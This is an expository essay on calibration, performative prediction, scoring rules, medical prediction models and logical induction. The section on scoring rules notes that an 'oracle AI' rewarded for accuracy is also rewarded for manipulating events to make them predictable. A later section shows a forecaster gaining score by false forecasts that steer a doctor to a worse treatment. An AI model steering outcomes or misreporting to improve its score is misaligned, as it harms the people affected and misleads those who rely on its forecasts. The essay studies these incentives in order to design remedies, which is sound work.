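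When the forecaster's random draw stays hidden from the machine, the classical methods keep the total calibration error over T days to the order of T^(2/3). To see why, suppose the forecaster knew each day's true probability and rounded it to one of m values. Rounding would contribute an error of about T/m. Chance variation would contribute about √(T/m) for each group of about T/m days with the same forecast, or √(mT) over all m groups. The two errors are equal when m is T^(1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3). The minimax theorem shows that a forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities can do just as well by randomising.

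That bound stood for more than two decades, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) improved it in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* by studying a game that Qiao and Valiant had introduced to prove limits on forecasters. The game is played on a row of cells that represent possible forecasts. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or minus sign in it to show whether events given that forecast have been more or less common than predicted. The second player may also erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right.

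Erasing a sign represents using a new day's forecast to correct an old error. Suppose the event has happened too rarely on days when the forecaster said 40 percent. If today's probability is 60 percent, saying 40 percent again will reduce the shortfall on average. Dagan and colleagues found a strategy that leaves few enough signs on the board to bring the calibration error below T^(2/3), to T^(2/3 − ε) for some positive ε that they didn't calculate.

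Their proof didn't give a practical algorithm, because it first lets the forecaster see the true probabilities and then uses the minimax argument to remove this help. Zhang gave an efficient algorithm in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3 − ε)) Error Bound* (2026). Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026). This is the best guarantee so far, but the gain is small. Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, the bound on total error falls from 10,000 to about 9,500.

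The best known lower bound, also from Dagan and colleagues, is of the order of T^0.54389, or about 1,800 over a million days by the same calculation. Their opponent sets its probabilities without looking at the forecasts, so a forecaster can't avoid this much error even when nothing reacts to her forecasts. Nobody knows where the true rate lies between this exponent and the upper bound's.

Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that an opponent can force a smooth calibration error of the order of √T, which matches the best methods. Tossing a fair coin every day isn't enough to do this, because the forecaster can cancel her past errors by shading her forecasts slightly up or down. Ji and Gu's opponent makes this harder by raising the probability of the event when it has happened more often than she forecast, and lowering it when the event has happened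 less often. Once her accumulated error reaches √T/3, the opponent repeats the same outcome every day so that she can never undo it.

Ji and Gu also cite a deterministic method by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that works on every sequence of outcomes, so it works even if the machine reads the method's forecasts. Over T days, the method guarantees a calibration distance of at most 2√T + 1, where calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make the record perfectly calibrated. Over a million days the limit is 2,001, an average of 0.2 percentage points per forecast. Since √T is also the best possible rate when the forecasts are hidden, revealing them increases the best achievable distance by at most a constant factor.

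Calibration distance measures how much the forecasts would have to change to be calibrated, with the outcomes held fixed. For the forecaster who alternates between 50.01 and 49.99 percent, every forecast would change to 50 percent, a shift of only 0.01 percentage points. But if she had said 50 percent every day, the machine would have prevented the event every time.

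## A published forecast that changes the outcome

The machines in the previous section read forecasts to defeat them. People rarely have that aim, but they still react to forecasts. Drivers avoid a road that the radio says will be busy, and savers take their money out of a bank that a newspaper says will fail. To be right, a forecaster has to allow for these reactions before she publishes.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would influence the economy and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In two papers from 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued instead that a forecast can change what happens and still come true. An election forecast may lead voters to join the side expected to win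 (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the side expected to lose (an underdog effect).

### Correct after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. For a public prediction, the reaction function f gives the true probability f(p) of the event once the forecaster has announced p. Her forecast is correct if f(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point. This is the same as the calibration condition P(event | forecast = p) = p, unless something else connects her choice of p with the event, as the headaches did at the observatory.

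If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because f(0) is a probability, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere, and there f(p) = p. For events with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result. The argument requires continuity, so it doesn't apply to the threshold rule in the previous section, which jumps at 50 percent.

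For example, suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p that a candidate will win an election, and a bandwagon effect makes the true probability

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

She wins with probability 0.3 if the paper gives her no chance, and 0.8 if it forecasts a certain win. The only fixed point is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

The paper could find this number by trial and error. Suppose it first announces 0.2, and its pollster finds that the probability is now 0.4. It then announces 0.4, the pollster measures again, and so on, with each forecast replacing the last in voters' minds. The table shows what happens for this reaction function and two others, in which voters favour the underdog.

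| Announcement | f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p | f(p) = 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.2 |
| Fixed point | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With a slope of 0.5 or −0.5, each new forecast is half as far from the fixed point as the one before. In general, if the slope stays between −L and L for some L below 1, there is exactly one fixed point and re-forecasting converges to it. With a slope of −1, the forecasts alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, although 0.5 would have been correct. So the 1954 argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster may still need to know a lot about f to find it.

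### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

A steeper reaction function can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

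f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct once the paper publishes it. If a paper always forecasts 10 percent in such cases, 10 percent of the banks will have runs, and if it always forecasts 90 percent, 90 percent of them will. Both papers would be perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to choose the first, even though depositors would much prefer it.

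The result of repeated re-forecasting depends on the first forecast. If the first forecast is 0.5, the next is 0.476 and later ones fall towards 0.1, but if it is 0.7, the next is 0.718 and later ones rise towards 0.9. The slope of f at 0.6 is about 1.2, so any small error there grows, and the forecasts reach 0.6 only if they start there.

### Why rewarding accuracy doesn't produce correct forecasts

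Even if calibration doesn't determine which fixed point a forecaster should report, we might hope that rewarding accuracy would lead her to one of them. The usual way to reward accuracy is with a proper scoring rule, which gives her a score based on her forecast and the outcome. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when her forecast doesn't influence the outcome, she maximises her expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. One such rule penalises her by the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

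Oesterheld and colleagues show that these rules no longer reward correct forecasts when the forecast has an influence. In the election, the forecaster's penalty is (1 − p)² if the candidate wins and p² if she loses, so the expected penalty is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

This expected penalty falls as p rises, so her best report is 1. The candidate then wins with probability 0.8, so the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it still scores better than the correct one. This is possible because the expected penalty is the sum of the squared error of the forecast, (p − f(p))², and the variance of the outcome, f(p)(1 − f(p)).

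| Report | Probability of winning | Squared error of the forecast | Variance of the outcome | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Unlike a forecaster without influence, this one can reduce the variance by making the election less close. Exaggerating adds 0.04 to her penalty because her forecast is wrong, but reduces it by 0.08 because the outcome is easier to predict. As a side effect, the candidate's chance of winning rises from 60 to 80 percent.

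The bank is a worse case. Under the same rule, the newspaper's best report is that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6 percent and the expected penalty 0.054. The correct forecasts of 10 and 90 percent each have an expected penalty of 0.09. Even if the newspaper had to choose among the three correct forecasts, 60 percent would not score best under any strictly proper rule, since Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring correct forecast never lies between two others.

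They are partly interested in "oracle AI", a proposed kind of AI that makes predictions but doesn't pursue its own goals. If its developers reward it for accuracy on events that its answers influence, they also reward it for making those events more predictable. In a model of yes-or-no predictions, Chan had already found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and had constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it.

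### How large is the error?

The same trade-off exists under every strictly proper scoring rule. Let G(p) be the score a forecaster expects if she reports p and the event has probability p. If she reports p when the probability is q, she expects G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), which is the height at q of the tangent to G at p. For a strictly proper rule, G curves upward, so the tangent lies below G everywhere except at p, and misreporting lowers her expected score.

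When q is f(p), she chooses the tangent and also the place where we measure it. If her best report lies strictly between 0 and 1 and all the functions are smooth, setting the derivative of her expected score to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is the error in her forecast. It is zero only if she has no influence on the event at that point, or if G is flat there, so that a slightly higher fixed point would score no better than a slightly lower one. Either would be a coincidence, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a reaction function drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the probability that any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best report is zero.

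The formula also limits the error. For the squared penalty, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − 1/2, so the error is the slope of f multiplied by the report's distance from 50 percent. If the slope never exceeds L, the error is at most L/2. In the election, this limit is 25 points and the actual error is 20. A weaker influence produces a much smaller error. If f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, the fixed point is still 0.6, but the best report is 63.3 percent and the true probability is then 60.7 percent.

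The logarithmic rule scores her by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Claiming certainty is now too risky, because a single wrong prediction would bring an infinite penalty. In the original election, her best report falls to about 82.4 percent, and the candidate then wins with probability 71.2 percent. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound for this rule is about 0.22 times L, less than half the bound for the squared penalty.

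The report can be further from the fixed point than from the true probability, because the event's probability has moved in the same direction as the report. If L is below 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − L. In the election, this bound is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which equals the distance from the report of 1 to the fixed point of 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear reaction functions with five possible outcomes, using the squared penalty. On average, the best report was a distance of 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point, with each list of five probabilities treated as a point in space. These are toy models, and real voters or savers may react nothing like random functions, but the errors are large enough to matter.

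### Changing the reward

Based on the formula, one remedy is to choose a scoring rule that makes G′/G″ small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues show that exponential scoring rules do this for events with two outcomes. If G(p) is e^(Kp)/K, then G′/G″ is 1/K, and a large enough K makes the error as small as we like.

However, the stakes become very uneven. To keep the error to one percentage point when the slope is 0.5, K has to be 50. The penalty for a given mistake is then about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human expert would need enormous payments near 2/3 or tiny ones near 1/2, and an AI system trained this way might learn little about probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a strong guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error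 arbitrarily small for all reaction functions with a given limit on their slope.

A more direct remedy is to stop charging the forecaster for variance. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose estimating the squared error of the forecast from several cases that received it. If the event happens in a share s of n independent cases, their estimate is

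(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for luck, which would make s differ a little from the true probability even if the forecast were perfect. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability of 1 in each of 100 elections like ours, and the candidate wins 80. The estimate is 0.04 − 0.0016, or about 0.038. If she announces 0.6 each time and the candidate wins 60, the estimate is about −0.002. On average the correct forecast scores zero and every incorrect one scores worse, so she no longer gains by exaggerating.

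This works no matter how the forecast affects the event, as long as a correct forecast exists. But it needs at least two comparable cases, so it can't be used for a one-time election. It also can't distinguish between fixed points, since all three correct forecasts of a bank run would score zero on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer to change how the forecaster uses the score. She treats the current probability q as fixed, announces the report that scores best against it, and repeats the process with the new probability, so she never gets credit for changing q. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report against a fixed q is q itself, so this process is the re-forecasting that led from 0.2 to 0.6. Prediction markets can have a similar effect. If no trader can move the price much, nobody gains much by trying to influence the event, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that the market's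 forecast settles close to a fixed point.

### Stable and optimal models

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended these ideas to machine learning, under the name performative prediction. They consider a model with parameters θ that makes predictions about many people, instead of a single forecast. They replace the reaction function with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys the model with parameters θ. A bank's model of who will repay a loan, for example, affects who gets loans and on what terms, and so affects who repays.

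"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two ways for a model to be good. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this one produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each model is scored on the data it produces itself. If the election forecast is the whole model and the loss is squared error, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal.

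Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the gain from switching models into learning, which means fitting current conditions better, and steering, which means changing those conditions. In the election, switching the forecast from 0.6 to 1 would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.40 if the candidate's chances stayed at 60 percent, so the gain from learning is negative. But the switch also raises her chances to 80 percent, which brings the loss down to 0.20.

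They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data from a stable model never give its owner a reason to change it. Stability is therefore easy to check, but optimality is much harder, since nobody can see the data a different model would have produced without deploying that model.

Companies often deal with changing data by retraining their models. The main theorem from 2020 says when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. It uses three quantities:

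- ε limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the model.
- γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model.
- β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For the election forecast, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the factor is 0.5, which matches the halving in the table of announcements. If any one of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may not converge.

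Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later showed that a company can retrain on one data point at a time and still reach the stable model. If it collects more data between releases, it needs fewer releases but more data in total. Optimal models remain harder to find than stable ones, because the loss can have several separate low points even when the underlying problem is simple. Jagadeesan and colleagues search for them by deploying different models and using the data from each to estimate how well untried models would do.

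The same framework covers models that learn from their own output. Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining a generative model on data that includes its own output is stable if the share of generated data is small enough. Taori and Hashimoto found that consistent calibration is enough for stability in a simple model of how such feedback amplifies bias.

Most of these results require the data to change gradually as the model changes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes this requirement for models that affect outcomes but not the characteristics of the people whose outcomes they predict. It uses the online forecasting methods from the previous section to construct a single randomised predictor that passes a chosen collection of calibration tests, however abruptly people react. With n observations, the predictor's error on these tests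 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as if nobody reacted.

The choice of tests still matters. Against the threshold rule, a predictor that randomly forecasts 49.99 or 50.01 percent does well on continuous tests, as the alternating forecaster in the previous section does, but it fails a test restricted to forecasts below 50 percent.

Perdomo also proves that a calibrated predictor can have the largest squared error of any predictor, when each is measured on the outcomes its own forecasts help produce. For example, if an event happens with exactly the probability someone announces, so that f(p) = p, every forecast is calibrated. A forecaster who says 50 percent has an expected squared error of 0.25, the largest possible here, while one who says 100 percent has no error. This is a good reason not to treat calibration as the only goal, but lower error isn't always a better goal.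 If the event is a bank failure, the 100 percent forecast has no error, but depositors could lose their money.

### Medical models that change treatment

Doctors use prediction models to decide whom to treat, so a forecast can change a patient's outcome even if the patient never hears it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) study what happens when a hospital switches from treating everyone, or no one, to treating only patients whose predicted probability of some outcome is above a threshold.

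They prove that a model calibrated on the hospital's old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment doesn't change or the change makes no difference to the outcome. When the model gives each group its own prediction, calibration before deployment means that the prediction equals the group's old outcome rate, and calibration afterwards means that it equals the new rate, so the two rates must be the same. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not improved any group's outcomes, so it is useless for choosing treatments.

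For the same reason, deploying such a model doesn't harm anyone. The models that van Amsterdam and colleagues call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies keep their discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) but lose their calibration. Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital gives it only to the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours generally die sooner, so the model predicts a low chance of survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients the treatment would have helped.

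Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and used to give them all radiotherapy. Suppose also that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours, but that without it, six-month survival with fast-growing tumours falls from 40 to 20 percent.

| Tumour | Model's prediction | Survival when everyone was treated | Survival after deployment |
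|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because the patients with the worse predictions now do even worse. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that its model was working well.

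A calibration check would reveal the problem, since the model predicts 40 percent survival for a group in which 20 percent survive. But the usual response is to retrain the model. The new model predicts 60 and 20 percent for the two groups, and the hospital makes the same treatment decisions as before. Because deploying the model changes nothing, it is calibrated both before and after deployment, yet patients with fast-growing tumours still go without a treatment that would help them. In the terms of performative prediction, the hospital has reached a stable point, where its new data give it no reason to change the model.

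A model's accuracy can also decline because its predictions helped prevent harm. Suppose a model correctly predicts that, without treatment, 30 percent of a high-risk group and 10 percent of a low-risk group would have heart attacks, and doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The model is now badly calibrated for that group, and its AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56. Withdrawing the model because of this decline would bring back the heart attacks it helped prevent.

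To interpret a change in the AUC, we therefore need to know whether the outcome is good or bad and whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one. van Amsterdam and colleagues find that a rise indicates harm in half of the possible combinations. In their simulations, some harmful models had a rising AUC even when the effects of treatment were moderate. Their proofs cover only one two-valued characteristic, such as fast or slow growth, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one. But the example shows that a good AUC after deployment is not evidence that a model helps patients. They recommend randomised trials that compare outcomes between patients whose doctors have access to the model and patients whose doctors don't.

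### Forecasting each response separately

The radiotherapy model would have been more useful if it had given two predictions for patients with fast-growing tumours: 40 percent survival with treatment and 20 percent without. Both stay correct whatever the hospital does after reading them. Boeken and colleagues call such predictions conditional forecasts, and show that they can be correct even when the reaction function has no fixed point.

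Their example is a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50 percent, the government imposes social distancing and prevents the outbreak. Otherwise it does nothing and the outbreak happens. Like the threshold rule, this makes any unconditional forecast wrong. But a forecaster can correctly predict an outbreak without distancing and none with it. The government then imposes distancing, and no outbreak follows.

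A forecast conditional on the response works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through that response. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home before the government acts, what happens "without distancing" depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only when the forecast influences the outcome entirely through the response.

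A forecaster can score better on accuracy by giving a false forecast. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker chooses between two options, with success rates of 50 and 25 percent, by taking the one with the higher forecast. Suppose the options are treatments and the decision-maker is a doctor. If the forecaster honestly reports both rates, the doctor uses the better treatment and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20 percent for the better treatment and 25 percent for the worse one, the doctor uses the worse one and the expected squared error falls to about 0.19.

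Her record is then perfectly calibrated, because the worse treatment succeeds 25 percent of the time, as she said, and the doctor never tests her false forecast. If the doctor chooses treatments in another way, she may even score best by misreporting the success rate of the treatment the doctor then uses. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule prevents this for every way the decision-maker might respond.

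If the doctor always chooses the treatment that looks better, she can pay the forecaster mainly for successful treatments. Suppose she pays 1 for each success and adds a bonus of up to 0.2 for accuracy. The false forecast lowers each patient's chance of success by 0.25, which reduces the forecaster's expected pay by more than the whole bonus, so the forecaster earns more on average by being honest about the treatment the doctor will use. The doctor has to know in advance that the success rates differ by more than 0.2, but not which treatment is better.

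The doctor could also choose treatments partly at random, so that she sometimes tests each forecast. Chen and colleagues proposed dividing the score for each option by the probability that the decision-maker would choose it. If the doctor uses the less promising treatment for one patient in ten, each of those scores counts ten times, and the forecaster can no longer gain by steering her away from a treatment. But one patient in ten then gets the treatment that looks worse.

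## Logical induction and statements about the predictor itself

The earlier sections mostly assumed that a forecaster can work out everything that follows from what she knows. A real predictor often can't, because calculation takes time and memory, so it can be unsure about mathematical statements, including statements about its own forecasts.

### Uncertainty about calculations

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows its program can be unsure about the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she didn't see, or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which she hasn't had time to work out herself. The first kind of uncertainty is empirical and requires an observation to remove, while the second is logical and she can remove it just by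 thinking.

Alexei, who stands outside his video game, has only empirical uncertainty, but Emmy, who is part of her world, also has logical uncertainty. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, points out that an embedded agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe and still be unable to work out most of the consequences.

Those consequences include her own forecasts. If her program takes an hour to produce a forecast, she usually can't know after half an hour what it will be, even though the program and its data already determine it. She can't solve this by running a complete model of herself in her head, because the model would be as big as she is. One reader of Demski and Garrabrant objected that some fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves. Another replied that this requires an infinite set, and a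 computer's memory is finite.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Any statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

We could start with probabilities that ignore most of mathematics and update them by Bayes's theorem whenever someone proves something. According to MIRI, the resulting beliefs swing wildly instead of settling down. This happens because none of the reasoner's initial hypotheses is correct, which is the failure of realizability described earlier.

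Another approach begins with the Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A coherent reasoner never accepts one, but anyone who has proved a theorem that a limited reasoner hasn't can get her to accept one. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require her to avoid only the Dutch books that a fast program could find.

### A market in mathematical statements

They express this requirement in terms of a stock market, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures". Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 percent.

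A theorem prover gradually shows which statements are true. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

The traders are computer programs. On day n, each trader outputs a formula for how many shares it will buy or sell at any given prices. The time it takes to produce the formula can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The formula must also be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

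We value a trader's shares each day under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that obeys the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each assignment gives the trader a net worth. A trader exploits the market if these net worths, over all days and all assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a reasoner with such prices is called a logical inductor.

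Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $4.50 at risk, because it has bought only nine shares by then. By day 100, it has paid $50 for shares worth $100. Its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so these prices fail the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true but can never prove either one. A trader who buys ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents spends $5 on shares worth at least $10.

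The criterion has strong consequences for both proof and calibration, though it is defined without using either. For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but there is no proof that it always will. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and the theorem prover can eventually prove it by running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, even if the proof won't appear until much later. Otherwise a trader could wait for a price below, say, 95 cents, buy one share, wait for the proof, and repeat. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than a dollar at risk.

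### How the algorithm finds its prices

The prices and the traders' orders depend on each other, but a consistent set of both exists because the orders vary continuously with the prices. Suppose one trader's order for a sentence is 4(0.7 − x) shares at price x, and another's is 2(0.4 − x), where a negative order means a sale. At a price of 0.6, the first buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so the traders as a group neither buy nor sell and can't make a profit.

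With many sentences, the price of one can affect the orders for another. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the traders want to buy, or lowers it by the number they want to sell, and keeps it between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders as a group buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so they can't profit, whichever sentences are true.

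The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the group can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. This allows 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, for a total below $1.

There are infinitely many possible traders, so the algorithm adds one to the group each day. It makes a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and divides the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(k+b), so the whole group can never lose more than $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions could too. That version's profit would be unlimited even after scaling down, and so would the group's. But the prices keep the group's profit below $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

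### When are the prices calibrated?

To check calibration, we need a sequence of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time and that the theory either proves or refutes. We compare the price of the nth sentence on day n with its truth value. For example, the nth sentence might state that some very late digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 10 cents if there is no efficient way to predict these digits.

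The calibration theorem for logical inductors uses a window of prices with sloping edges. For a window from 79 to 81 cents with edges half a cent wide, a sentence priced at 80 cents counts fully, one priced at 79.25 cents counts half, and one priced outside the window doesn't count. Suppose the total weight in the window grows without limit. If the weighted share of true sentences converges, its limit is between 79 and 81 percent. If it doesn't converge, it returns to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

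Like ordinary calibration, this is a weak requirement. A reasoner who has priced too many false sentences at around 80 cents could still pass by putting some sentences she is sure of in the same window. A second theorem, called recurring unbiasedness, rules out more of these tricks. An examiner gives each day a weight from 0 to 1, using any polynomial-time rule that depends continuously on the prices so far. If the total weight is infinite, the weighted average of price minus truth value has zero as a limit point, so it comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero.

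Suppose zero were not a limit point of the average error. As the total weight grows, each new sentence changes the average less, so the average can't cross zero without coming close to it. It would therefore end up permanently above or below zero by some margin, and a trader could profit from that reliable bias. If the average error keeps changing sign, a trader may have no way of knowing which side to bet on.

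Dawid's theorem shows only that a Bayesian forecaster expects to be calibrated. The logical induction theorems are about which sentences are actually true, and they don't assume that the reasoner began with a correct hypothesis. But they consider only tests that are continuous and fast to compute. Weak calibration has the same continuity requirement, and in both cases it allows a forecaster to avoid randomising.

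### Why slow feedback weakens the guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the prices are reasonable but the average error never settles. They divide a sequence of sentences into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster says that the same very late digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict that digit should price each sentence at 50 cents.

Suppose the clusters happen to alternate between false and true. After the cluster of 1,000 sentences, 91 percent of the sentences so far are true (1,010 of 1,111). After the next 10,000, the share is 9 percent. It keeps swinging between roughly these two figures, and her record looks right only on the days when the share passes through 50 percent.

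If she learned the digit after the first sentence of each cluster, she could price the rest correctly, but the answer comes too late. An examiner could reduce the problem by limiting the total weight he gives to sentences that come up while earlier ones are still undecided. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the share of true sentences approaches 50 percent under every such weighting that the traders could compute, the prices approach 50 cents, even though the unweighted record keeps fluctuating.

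Slow feedback can greatly reduce what a trader gains from a bias in prices, because the trader has to limit its risk. Suppose shares in 1,000 sentences cost 50 cents each and pay $1 if the sentence is true, and 600 of the sentences are true. If a trader has $1 and learns nothing until the end, it can buy two shares in total, spread evenly over the sentences, and gain 20 cents. If it learns each answer before the next bet, it can stake a fifth of its money each time. Each true sentence then multiplies its money by 1.2 and each false one by 0.8, so after all 1,000 sentences it has over $500 million, whatever the order.

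This difficulty didn't arise with the slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, because every sentence in that sequence was true, so a trader who held one share at a time couldn't pick a losing one. But if a bias appears only in the average over many sentences, the few that the trader has time to bet on may not show it.

The third theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, avoids the problem by having the examiner check fewer days. The examiner gives weight only to days on a list, chosen so that a program can work out whether each selected sentence is true before the next selected day. Here "before" means in a number of steps at most proportional to the next selected day's number. The average error then converges to zero.

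The list may have to be very sparse. If deciding the nth sentence takes about 2ⁿ steps, the examiner could use days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The next day would be 2^65,536, a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

### A sentence about its own price

A language that can describe computer programs can also describe the algorithm that sets the prices. For each day n, we can use a construction due to the logician Kurt Gödel to write a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents.

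This is the threshold rule from the discussion of counterpredictive machines, with the threshold moved from 50 to 80 percent, so no price is correct. Yet Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 80 cents. For any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the price converges to p dollars.

If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells a share gains 90 cents. A trader could buy whenever the price was clearly below 80 cents and sell whenever it was clearly above, holding one bet at a time, and it would win every bet. If the price were clearly above or below 80 cents on infinitely many days, this trader would exploit the market. So for any margin, however small, the price eventually stays within that margin of 80 cents.

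But the price can't stay at exactly 80 cents, because then every sentence would be false and a trader who sold a share each day would always win. Those sales push the price just below 80 cents on some days, and the sentences for those days are true. If this happened on too many days, buyers would profit overall and push the price back up. In the long run, the price might be 79.99 cents on four days out of five and 80.01 cents on the fifth, with both figures moving closer to 80. About 80 percent of the sentences would then be true.

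Recurring unbiasedness guarantees that the share of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80 percent infinitely often. If the examiner leaves enough time between days for a program to recalculate each price, unbiasedness from feedback guarantees that the share converges to 80 percent.

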